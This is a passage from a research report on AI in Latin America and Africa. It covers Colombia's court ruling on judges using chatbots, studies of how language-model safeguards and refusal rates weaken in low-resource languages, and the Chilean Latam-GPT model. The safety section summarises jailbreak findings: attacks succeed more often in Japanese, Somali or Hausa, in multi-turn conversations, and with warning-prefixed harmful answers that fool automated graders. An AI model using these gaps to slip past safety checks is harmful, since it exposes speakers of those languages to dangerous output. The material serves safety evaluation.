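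The Court discussed the Brussels effect and warned that imported rules can be irrelevant, ineffective or even counterproductive. It took much of its vocabulary and many of its examples from abroad, but based its conclusions about judges on the Colombian constitution and case law. The Court borrowed more selectively than Brazil's senators, who adopted the structure of a European law.

The borrowing also introduced an error. Although the Court was telling judges to verify a chatbot's answers, it did not verify a submission from the group Mujeres TIC before repeating its claim that Estonia had piloted a robot judge for small claims. Estonia's justice ministry had publicly denied this in 2022.

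### The guidelines and what followed

The Court gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that runs Colombia's judiciary, four months from notification to publish guidelines. These had to include the ban on replacing a judge's reasoning with AI and make an identifiable person accountable for each use. The Consejo also had to train judges, monitor how courts use AI and publish the results.

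The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) promised to comply fully with the ruling, and its president, Diana Remolina, said the ruling backed the approach it was already developing. In October the Consejo sent the ruling to all judicial staff through *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024). On 16 December it adopted the guidelines, *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024), for the "respectful, responsible, secure and ethical" use of AI in the judiciary.

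In the preamble, which the Council of Europe has published in English, the Consejo warns that AI tools may produce falsehoods and discriminatory biases that lead to violations of fundamental rights. It expects specialised tools under human supervision to overcome some of these limitations. This fits the Court's wish for the judiciary to build its own system, which would also keep case files away from private companies.

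There is little evidence of compliance, and the clearest sanction was against a lawyer, not a judge. In order AC739-2026, the Supreme Court's civil chamber punished him for including non-existent, AI-generated legal material in a challenge to a judgment from Villavicencio. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* overstates this as a ruling against employees in general. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) notes that Colombian courts have dealt with misuse of AI in court filings.

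Invented citations are the easiest abuse to catch, because anyone can look up the case. If a judge asks a chatbot whether a witness is credible and rewrites the answer in his own words, the parties have no citation to check. They can appeal, ask for the ruling to be annulled or file a new *tutela*, but only if they suspect that he used AI.

Training seems to lag behind the ruling. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia AI Justice Atlas* describes AI training in the justice system as "not mandatory or systematic", although the Court made training a condition of responsible use.

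### The part played by local research

In his 2023 essay, Gutiérrez proposed that judges' use of AI should be informed, transparent, ethical and responsible. The Court used the same four adjectives, in the same order, and added respect for privacy. It had asked him for evidence and also cited guidelines he had written for universities. But these words are common in writing on AI ethics, so the match isn't proof of copying. The Court also heard from more than twenty other people and organisations, including OpenAI, which makes his influence hard to isolate.

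His university was also working with the Consejo before the ruling, and ran a course on AI for judicial staff with the Consejo's judicial school. Remolina opened a round table on AI regulation in 2024, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Relatoría/Memorias de la Tercera Mesa Multi-Actor sobre Regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024).

Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed the participants and received 1,391 replies at the start of the course and 824 at the end. They had carried out a third survey by July 2024. People who take a course on AI probably know and use it more than their colleagues, so the course surveys can't show how common AI use is in Colombian courts. The course surveys also predate the ruling, but they would be a useful baseline if somebody repeated them.

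Gutiérrez also studies how other parts of government use algorithms. The Universidad de los Andes keeps a public database on the subject, with an entry for the Consejo's guidelines. Such records help courts and journalists find out which public bodies use AI and which rules apply to them.

### Could other countries do the same?

The *tutela* brought the case to the Constitutional Court cheaply, but the mother's complaint was about fees and transport. The Court examined ChatGPT because its own magistrates wanted to, and because it can take up questions that neither side has raised, consult experts and give orders to the body that runs the judiciary. A more timid court, using the same complaint procedure, might have ruled only on the fees and transport.

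A concrete dispute helped too, since the magistrates could read and retry the questions Padilla had asked. Such disputes are not rare. *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever* (Gutiérrez, 2023) described two more cases from a single week in March 2023. Peru and Mexico also have constitutional complaints, so the hardest condition to meet may be an independent court that is willing to act. In El Salvador, for example, the legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021, and their replacements are unlikely to restrict the government's use of AI.

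Courts can also write rules for themselves without waiting for a case, even in countries without a *tutela* or a powerful constitutional court. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Río Negro, the high court of an Argentine province, adopted a protocol on generative AI by administrative decision in its *Acordada N° 15/2024* (2024), more than two months before the Consejo issued its guidelines. Other courts could start from the regional guidelines in CEJA's *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales de las Americas* (2025), published by a justice research centre in the inter-American system. But judges can drop their own protocol as easily as they adopted it, whereas a Colombian who loses a case because a judge used a chatbot carelessly can invoke a constitutional right.

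Foreign interest in the Colombian ruling is so far mostly academic. Losano (2026) discusses it in a Spanish law journal article, *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, but this does not mean that courts elsewhere will adopt the rules.

T-323 applies to the judiciary and did not require OpenAI to change its product. The Constitutional Court has also ruled on software used elsewhere in government. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the court found a violation of the right to public information when authorities refused to disclose the source code of a public health app. The app was CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, and Gutiérrez had filed the *tutela*. A similar order in Salta would have let outsiders examine the pregnancy model that the ministry was actually using.

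## Do safeguards hold in other languages?

The Colombian court could tell judges to check a chatbot's answers, but its ruling did not change the chatbot. How a chatbot responds to a dangerous request depends mainly on its training. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline, and often add filters that screen questions and answers. They do most of this work in English. A model that declines a request in English may not decline it in Kiswahili, and someone has to test it to find out.

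The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers write or borrow a list of such requests, translate it, give every version to the model and grade the answers. If the model declines 95 of 100 requests in English and 60 in Hausa, the gap is 35 percentage points.

Poor translation can make a model look safer than it is, because a model can't give a useful answer to a question that makes no sense. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that attacks on commercial models succeeded more often with human translators than with Google Translate, by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

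Even an accurately translated question may not test what it was meant to test. In one international test, Canadian reviewers found that some copyright questions were harmless in Canada because the copyright had expired there. Newer benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) therefore try to adapt questions to the place. For *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and seven African languages, people wrote new questions in English. The team dropped those that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 easily refused, then translated and localised the rest. This filtering makes the benchmark harder, so its failure rates would probably exaggerate how often a model fails on ordinary harmful requests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages and uses whole conversations, so graders can judge the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions.

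### Nine public institutes test ten languages

The international test was a joint project of public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all members of an international network of AI institutes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the work, which was done in the period leading up to February 2025. Singapore led the project and ran Mistral Large, from a French company, and Google's Gemma 2, both open-weight models that anyone can download.

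The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes left out Spanish, Portuguese and every Indigenous language of Latin America, so the results are only indirect evidence about that region.

The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). Some prompts were harmless. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. A third model graded the answers, then human reviewers did the same. Where the grades differed, the human one counted.

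Reviewers recorded the share of answers that were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. A model could give an acceptable answer without refusing, for example by suggesting something legal. One model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7%. In every language, both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. The shortfall extended beyond languages with little training text to Mandarin and Japanese. In the privacy category, English results were worse than those in some other languages, by up to about 14%.

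Some gaps are much larger than those averages suggest. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to those prompts only about 50% of the time. Japan's institute reported that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brazil's Federal University of Goiás, tested 14 models in English and Portuguese and found that the share of attacks a model withstood varied by up to 42% depending on which minority group was targeted.

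In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. One model officially supports several languages and the other only English, which might explain the difference. But the institutes anonymised the scores, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between these models would know that the choice matters a great deal but not which one to pick.

Kenya's institute wrote the chapter on Kiswahili. Its reviewers found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, were entirely in English, repeated the question, or dealt with a different one. Sometimes a model gave part of a harmful answer in Kiswahili before declining, although it had declined outright in English. A tester who didn't know the language would probably miss failures like these, which supports the case for local testers. But the chapter gives examples without counts, so it is hard to tell how common each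 problem is.

### How far can a model grade another model?

In six of the ten languages, the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Kiswahili was not among the six. This matters for small institutes that want to test many languages, because the low cost of automated grading will tempt them to rely on it.

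The human reviewers and the automated grader disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader tended to accept these. In Japan's chapter, human reviewers judged 81 answers unacceptable in a set of 400 from one model, and the grader caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so all its errors about acceptability made the models look safer. Without human reviewers, the first model would have scored about 90% on that set instead of 80%.

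In Kiswahili, the grader wrongly rejected some answers that Kenyan reviewers considered safe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

Human grades are not perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Reviewers could also see the automated verdict and which model had written the answer. Some may have been swayed by that verdict, in which case the published disagreement rates are too low. The institutes also ran the test only once for most languages.

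### Larger gaps in West African languages and Somali

Two smaller studies by single authors report much wider gaps than the joint test. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

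These figures are weak evidence of the size of the gap. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points. The grading program looked mainly for English phrases such as "I can't" and would have counted a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English prompts were also worded more plainly than the others, which mixes the effects of wording and language. Faruna also miscalculates his measure of how much of the English refusal rate disappears in each language. He gives 55% for Igala, which is 90 minus 35, but his formula yields 61%.

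If his rates are right, about 31 of the 56 answers in the four languages were not refusals. He describes four harmful answers, one per language, and it isn't clear how many of the others would have helped anyone do harm.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) deals with that problem much better. Dahir gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, then sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, which might be gibberish, off topic or in the wrong language.

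### Why incoherent answers need their own category

Suppose researchers give a model 100 dangerous requests in English and in a second language. They repeat the test in the second language after the developer improves the model's command of it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers | Refusal rate | Refusals as a share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
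| English | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Other language, before | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 89% |
| Other language, after | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40% | 42% |

Both models refuse 40% of the time in the other language, but the improved model gives eleven times as many harmful answers. A researcher who counted every non-refusal as harmful would see no difference between them. One who counted incoherent answers as safe would rate the original model 95% safe, the same as in English, although it is useless to most people who speak the language.

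The example also shows how a model can become more dangerous as it becomes more useful. If a developer improves a model's Somali but not its refusals in Somali, some of the gibberish may turn into clear instructions.

Dahir's results look more like the middle row of the table than the last one.

| Model | English: refused / harmful / unclear | Somali: refused / harmful / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 / 17 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 91 |
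| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 / 4 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 71 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 out of 400 in English to 97 in Somali, but harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. Dahir reread the 30 harmful Somali answers and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all of them from Gemma.

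He also asked each model 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them and the other three to 2% or fewer, so those three barely work in Somali. Gemma, which had the best Somali, also gave the most refusals and the most usable harmful answers. This fits the worry that models become more dangerous as they become more fluent, but the evidence comes from only one model.

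The grading seems sound for answers as clear-cut as these. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of it, and Dahir, a Somali speaker, agreed with all 74 grades he checked. He could see the model's grades while checking, and he expects more disagreement on borderline answers.

### What the safety datasets leave out

Developers and testers can only use the data they have. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets and examined the Hausa, Swahili (Kiswahili) and French parts separately. A dataset advertised as covering more than a dozen languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them.

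The audit looked for six kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Material originally written in the language covers four of the six in French, four in Swahili and only two in Hausa. Neither Swahili nor Hausa has any such material on self-harm or sexual content. For Hausa, none of the datasets covers self-harm, even in translation. People often talk about suicide indirectly, so a list of phrases translated from English is likely to miss some of those a Hausa speaker in distress would use.

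Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers collected posts about an election, while French has none, even though far more French text is available. The topics local researchers choose can therefore matter as much as the amount of text. Lists of harms also have gaps. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) include caste bias in *ASTRA*, a database of AI risks in India, and say that Western lists leave it out.

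Even careful work can produce uneven data. UbuntuGuard used the same procedure for Hausa and Swahili, with one native speaker checking twenty samples in each language. The Swahili translation of the written policies scored 93.30 for quality, but the Hausa translation scored 66.37, and UbuntuGuard released it despite setting a threshold of 70. The conversations translated well into both languages, so the low score isn't simply a sign that Hausa is too hard for the software.

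Four of the Swahili datasets draw on overlapping collections of tweets, so tests based on them are not independent of one another. Developers may also find less data than a paper reports. TukaBench describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but only 300 had been released at the time of the audit.

Onuoha and colleagues assigned one person to rate each language within a dataset, so other reviewers might judge some gaps differently. The missing categories and unreleased files are easier to verify than the severity ratings.

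### Two explanations for the missing refusals

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of models to explain why a model might refuse a request in English but not in Yoruba. One argues that the model still detects the harm, but that this often fails to trigger a refusal. The other finds that harmful requests in African languages mostly fail to activate the internal pattern associated with refusal in English.

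Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals in 23 languages. Three small models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of training text (including Spanish), 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba). They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they were not just refusing at random.

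A language model turns each request into long lists of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a request's position along it gives a harmfulness score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful requests in English typically score 10, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses any request that scores above 7. In Swahili, the typical scores might be 6 and 0. The scores for the two kinds of request would still differ clearly, but the model would not refuse a typical harmful request in Swahili.

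The real scores followed this pattern. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than chance. When Aziz and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, refusals rose in many of the low-resource settings, although some harmful requests were still not refused.

The proposed repair needs 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the new language, and it works without retraining the model. In the six low-resource languages, it widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. If this holds for larger models, a university group in a small country could supply the examples in a few days.

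Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how activations shift between harmless and harmful requests in English, then checked how much of that shift also appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For example, if the shift is ten steps north in English, but ten steps east and half a step north in Hausa, then Hausa retains 5% of the English signal.

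Most combinations of language and model retained less than 10%. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. In several cases the shift was slightly in the opposite direction. Literal translations and versions rewritten for the local culture produced very similar shifts, so the language itself seems to matter more than cultural references.

The studies conflict most directly over Qwen 2.5 in Swahili, which both tested. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored clearly higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues found that they scored slightly lower. Part of the reason may be that Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages and Oppong and colleagues used English alone. A signal that the ten languages share could easily be weaker along a direction derived only from English. The two teams also used different questions.

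For now, the first explanation has better support, because Aziz and colleagues compared the signals with the models' actual answers and changed those answers by changing the signal. Oppong and colleagues measured only activations, so their results can't show how often a model would have answered. Oppong and colleagues also suggest that models encode the harmful concepts without passing them to the safety mechanism, which is close to the first explanation. Each explanation could be right for different models and languages.

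A few dozen examples may be enough to repair a safeguard if the signal is present but too weak. If the signal is missing, developers will need to do much more safety training in the language itself, and the audit suggests that such data barely exist for Hausa.

### Do newer models close the gap?

Most of these results come from small or old models. The joint test used two models from 2024, the Somali study used four with at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both studies of activations used models of a similar size. A larger model trained on more languages might do much better, and there is some evidence of progress. According to the audit, about 83% of answers to one set of Swahili attacks were unsafe in 2023. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* finds that simply translating a harmful request no longer works well against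 commercial models.

The same study finds that longer conversations still produce harmful answers at high rates. In English, the rates ran from 52.7% to 83.6%, depending on the model, while the audit puts the range for low-resource languages at roughly 42% to 71%. The problem is therefore not mainly one of language, and better Swahili data alone would be unlikely to fix it.

Size doesn't guarantee improvement either. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested how readily six models endorse a user's opinion in 38 languages. To avoid gibberish, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prepared replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing. All six favoured agreement more often in the languages with the least training data than in well-resourced ones, by 11 to 36 points. The gap was about as wide on dangerous topics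 as on harmless ones.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, had almost no gap in the middle group, which included Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, but did badly in languages their safety training had not covered. Shah and colleagues conclude that whether safety training covers a language matters more than the model's size. That would be good news for regional models such as Latam-GPT, but the six models tested had only 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

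Companies' own reports on their newer models give a partial answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 97.84% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card. The summary describes minimal differences among Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This is the best evidence that a leading model can behave much the same in several major languages. It doesn't cover Spanish, Portuguese or Kiswahili, and all seven languages have far more text available than Somali or Igala.

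Other results are harder to use. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives multilingual safety as a change of a fraction of a percent from the previous model, so a buyer can't learn from it how often the model fails in any particular language. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. OpenAI tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages, and acknowledges that this doesn't directly measure how well it classifies content. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the model's output quality varies by language.

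Even if the newest models close the gap, results for small models will still matter in poorer countries. Small models are cheap and can run on an ordinary computer, and the World Bank recommends "small AI" to developing economies for reasons like these. Dahir notes that companies already build small models into products for African users. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't fix that copy, so years from now a clinic in Mogadishu could still be using one of the four models he tested.

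## Latam-GPT: a language model built in the region

In February 2026 Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT, a language model meant to reflect Latin America more accurately than foreign models do. Chile also hoped to reduce the region's dependence on American and Chinese technology, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Supporters call this goal technological sovereignty, the ability to choose, run and change the technology a country relies on without anyone else's permission. The project is the region's best-known attempt at what Neto calls building in parallel.

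According to TeleSemana, about 60 institutions from 15 countries took part. CENIA released the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) on 1 June, so anyone with powerful enough computers can run it.

### How CENIA made it

CENIA built Latam-GPT by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. The Latam-GPT model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes two steps. In the first, continued pretraining, CENIA trained the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 297 billion tokens of text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, CENIA used example answers to train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

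CENIA's training text includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Florez (2026), the leader of the pretraining team, explains in the slides *Latam GPT* that such sources should help because Latin American names and dialect words are rare in the huge web collections developers normally use, so a model has few examples to learn from. But Florez puts Llama's original training at about 15 trillion tokens, so CENIA's text added only about 2%.

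Florez estimates that the continued pretraining would cost $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens. His estimate that it would take six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips is too optimistic. Each chip would have to perform nearly two quadrillion operations a second continuously, which is about its theoretical maximum, and real training usually runs at less than half of that. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, $360,000 would pay for 29 days, which is more believable. The cost estimate seems to leave out salaries, data collection and failed runs.

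Latam-GPT has so far done little for Indigenous languages. Some of its training text is in these languages, but the model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported. The model may produce some Quechua or Guaraní, but CENIA did not optimise it for either, and safeguards tend to be weakest in languages like these.

### What it learned and what it forgot

CENIA published no test scores with the weights, so the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares Latam-GPT with Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. CENIA's project supplied both tests of regional knowledge. CHOCLO has 104,847 questions on subjects such as food, wildlife and traditions, and the trial version of Trueque has 500 human-reviewed questions.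 All the tests were in Spanish, and the table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional knowledge) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
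| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

CHOCLO has so many questions that the 1.9-point gain over Llama is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. The gain on Trueque could easily be chance, and Gemma won that test by almost 13 points.

Llama already had most of Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models on CHOCLO without any of CENIA's training. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, and Llama beat Gemma by 6.3. Araujo credits the regional text for the lead, but Llama's size is a likelier explanation, since larger models tend to remember more rare facts. CHOCLO may also overstate Latam-GPT's knowledge. The team built the test from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Florez's slides mention synthetic training data, so the model may have been trained on some of the same facts.

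A separate test, LatamQA, has 23,499 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* that every model they tested in Spanish did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on Spain and 81.5% on Spanish-speaking Latin America. The questions about Spain may be easier, so this result only suggests a gap in the models' knowledge.

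Karmim and colleagues had no results for Latam-GPT yet, but they tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. It scored 82.0% on the same Latin American questions, behind the general-purpose Mistral-medium at 83.9%. They write that it didn't outperform GPT-4.1-mini either, but their table shows it slightly ahead on Latin America and behind on Spain.

Latam-GPT's losses are larger than its gains. It scored almost 16 points below Llama on academic subjects and ten points below on school mathematics. The probable cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites older knowledge stored in the same parameters. Araujo couldn't tell which of the two training steps caused the losses, because CENIA hasn't released the intermediate version. Florez's slides suggest it was the first, since they show accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, falling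 from 73% to 63% during work on continued pretraining. His team tried making smaller adjustments and mixing science material back in.

### No published safety tests

CENIA doesn't appear to have published a safety evaluation of Latam-GPT. Neto found none for his survey, and the model card reports none. The card says a technical report is coming "soon" and leaves filtering, testing and misuse monitoring to whoever builds a product on the model.

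The omission matters more than it would for a model adapted from a finished chatbot. CENIA started from the base version of Llama, but it was mainly the separate Instruct version that Meta trained to decline dangerous requests. Latam-GPT therefore had to learn most of its refusals during CENIA's fine-tuning. The card lists following instructions, conversation and usefulness as the aims of this stage, and doesn't mention refusals.

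Florez's slides list a third stage, alignment, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers often use this method to teach refusals, but the card for version 1.0 describes only the first two stages. The fine-tuning examples may still have included some refusals, so the model isn't necessarily unsafe.

Finding out would be fairly easy. Brito and colleagues in Goiás have already tested 14 other models in English and Portuguese, and with public weights they wouldn't need CENIA's permission to add this one.

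In the card, CENIA says that nobody should use the model in areas such as health, education and justice without additional controls. Education ministries are to use it under CENIA's agreement with UNESCO, according to Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards*, and TeleSemana reports that CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services. Those projects could add controls, but a ministry will have trouble deciding which ones it needs if it doesn't know how often the model gives a bad answer to a teenager's question about self-harm.

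### Dependence on Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta's licence still governs the model. It allows commercial use but forbids certain applications, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The licence also requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", which explains the official name, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. Open-source licences don't normally restrict what people use the software for, so "open-weight" describes the model more accurately than "open source", the term Linna (2026) uses in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, a news item from the European Commission's open-source observatory.

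Latam-GPT also relies on American cloud providers. CENIA trained the model in Amazon's cloud, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America*, and now runs it on Microsoft's. In October 2026 Microsoft pledged $250,000 in cloud credits, to be used by February 2027, as the first phase of a two-year agreement that also covers technical help and joint research. The credits equal about 70% of what Florez thinks the main training stage cost. But CENIA can spend them only on Microsoft's cloud, and it will need more credits or other funding when they run out.

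CENIA could move the model to another host because it has the weights. But few users could run it without a cloud service, because the weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, which requires several expensive chips. Latam-GPT is therefore far from the cheap "small AI" that the World Bank recommends. Early use seems to have been modest. About a month after the last update in June, the project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed 891 downloads.

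How much sovereignty this provides depends on what goes wrong. If Meta stopped publishing open models tomorrow, CENIA could keep running and modifying its current model within the terms of the licence. But to build the next version, it would need either another company's model as a base or the money to train one from scratch.

### The region's computing power

CENIA also publishes the Latin American AI Index with CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for the region. The 2026 edition covers 20 countries. Brazil has 87.7% of their GPUs, the chips most used for AI, and 92% of their processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*. About a third of the region's people live in Brazil, so it has more than twenty times as much capacity per person as the other countries combined. But Brazilian AI researchers can't use all of it, because several of the country's largest supercomputers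 belong to the oil company Petrobras.

For the first time, the index also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. Canal-AR reports that these five countries have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per million inhabitants as the region, but TeleSemana (2026), in a separate article on the index's launch, describes Germany as 29 times larger than Brazil. Canal-AR's version fits the design of the comparison better. The average is still a poor guide to the region's gap with Germany, because Singapore, a small city-state with many data centres, may account for much of that average.

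The shortage affects training more than everyday use. At the launch, the telecoms expert Raúl Katz said the region has enough infrastructure to run the AI services he expects around the end of the decade. Training a large model requires many chips working together for weeks. The 2025 edition of the ILIA index found that more than half of the countries lacked high-performance infrastructure.

Brookings argues that sovereignty will depend on whether governments are willing to invest for the long term. The Latin American AI index finds that 85% of the countries it covers have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have budgeted for theirs, as TeleSemana and El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) report. It ranked Chile first for the fourth year running, but Corvalán (2026) notes in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*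 that Chile trails the European and Asian countries in infrastructure, research and adoption.

CENIA's double role is a reason to read the index's discussion of Latam-GPT with some caution. The contents page of CEPAL's *ILIA 2025*, published months before the model launched, lists it as a "success story".

### Is it worth owning a model?

Florez argues for ownership by asking who will decide what models censor, what they cost and when companies withdraw them. He predicts that by 2030 AI will do most knowledge work, and that whoever owns the models will keep the productivity gains while everyone else pays to rent them.

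Latam-GPT protects its users from suddenly losing access to a model, but so would a downloaded copy of Llama or Gemma. It gives governments little bargaining power, because a ministry can't credibly threaten to leave a foreign supplier for a model that does worse on most tests than a free one from Google. The skills its engineers gain are a better reason to build it. Engineers who have collected the text, trained the model and seen it get worse at mathematics can better judge foreign models, and they will still have that skill when Latam-GPT is out of date.

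At Florez's price, the computing is cheap by government standards, though critics sometimes call regional models a waste of scarce money. The larger drawback is probably that the work takes up the time of people who could be doing something else. In an earlier version of his essay, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base, so newer open models soon overtake it. He thinks the region might do better to collect data that can improve any model.

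One experiment supports him. A developer can let a model look up facts when it receives a question, without retraining it. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested this on LatamQA. Giving a model access to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, cut its errors by 72%, so a model that had missed 20 questions in 100 would now miss five or six. A graph designed with the test in mind cut errors by 78%, and looking up ordinary text worked even better.

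On CHOCLO, by contrast, Latam-GPT made only 3% fewer errors than Llama. The two tests differ in format, and a lookup system does especially well when its sources contain the answers, so the real difference between lookup and retraining is probably smaller. But it would have to be far smaller for retraining to be the better way to teach a model facts about Peruvian food. Retraining may still be better for things that are hard to look up, such as the tone of a joke in Caracas.

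Sharing the data has a political drawback. If CENIA published its whole collection, as it promised in the model card, Google and Meta could use it too, and a dependency theorist would see Latin America exporting raw material again. But Latin Americans who use those companies' chatbots would get better answers. The law is another obstacle. CENIA obtained its text through agreements with the institutions that held it, which limited how much it could collect, and according to the index, the region lacks specific rules on mining text to train models. Some institutions that agreed to supply text for a regional model may object to its use in other models.

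The project's supporters don't present it as a rival to ChatGPT, and CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, says it doesn't seek to compete with other initiatives (Bove, 2026, *Inteligencia artificial*). In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) uses the launch to ask which steps in technical innovation the region should put first.

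A shared set of safety tests would be worth building. The institutions that supplied court rulings and textbooks could write harmful requests in Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua and Guaraní and have native speakers grade the answers. The tests would work on Latam-GPT and on any foreign model a ministry might buy instead.

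## Buenos Aires: building a safety research community

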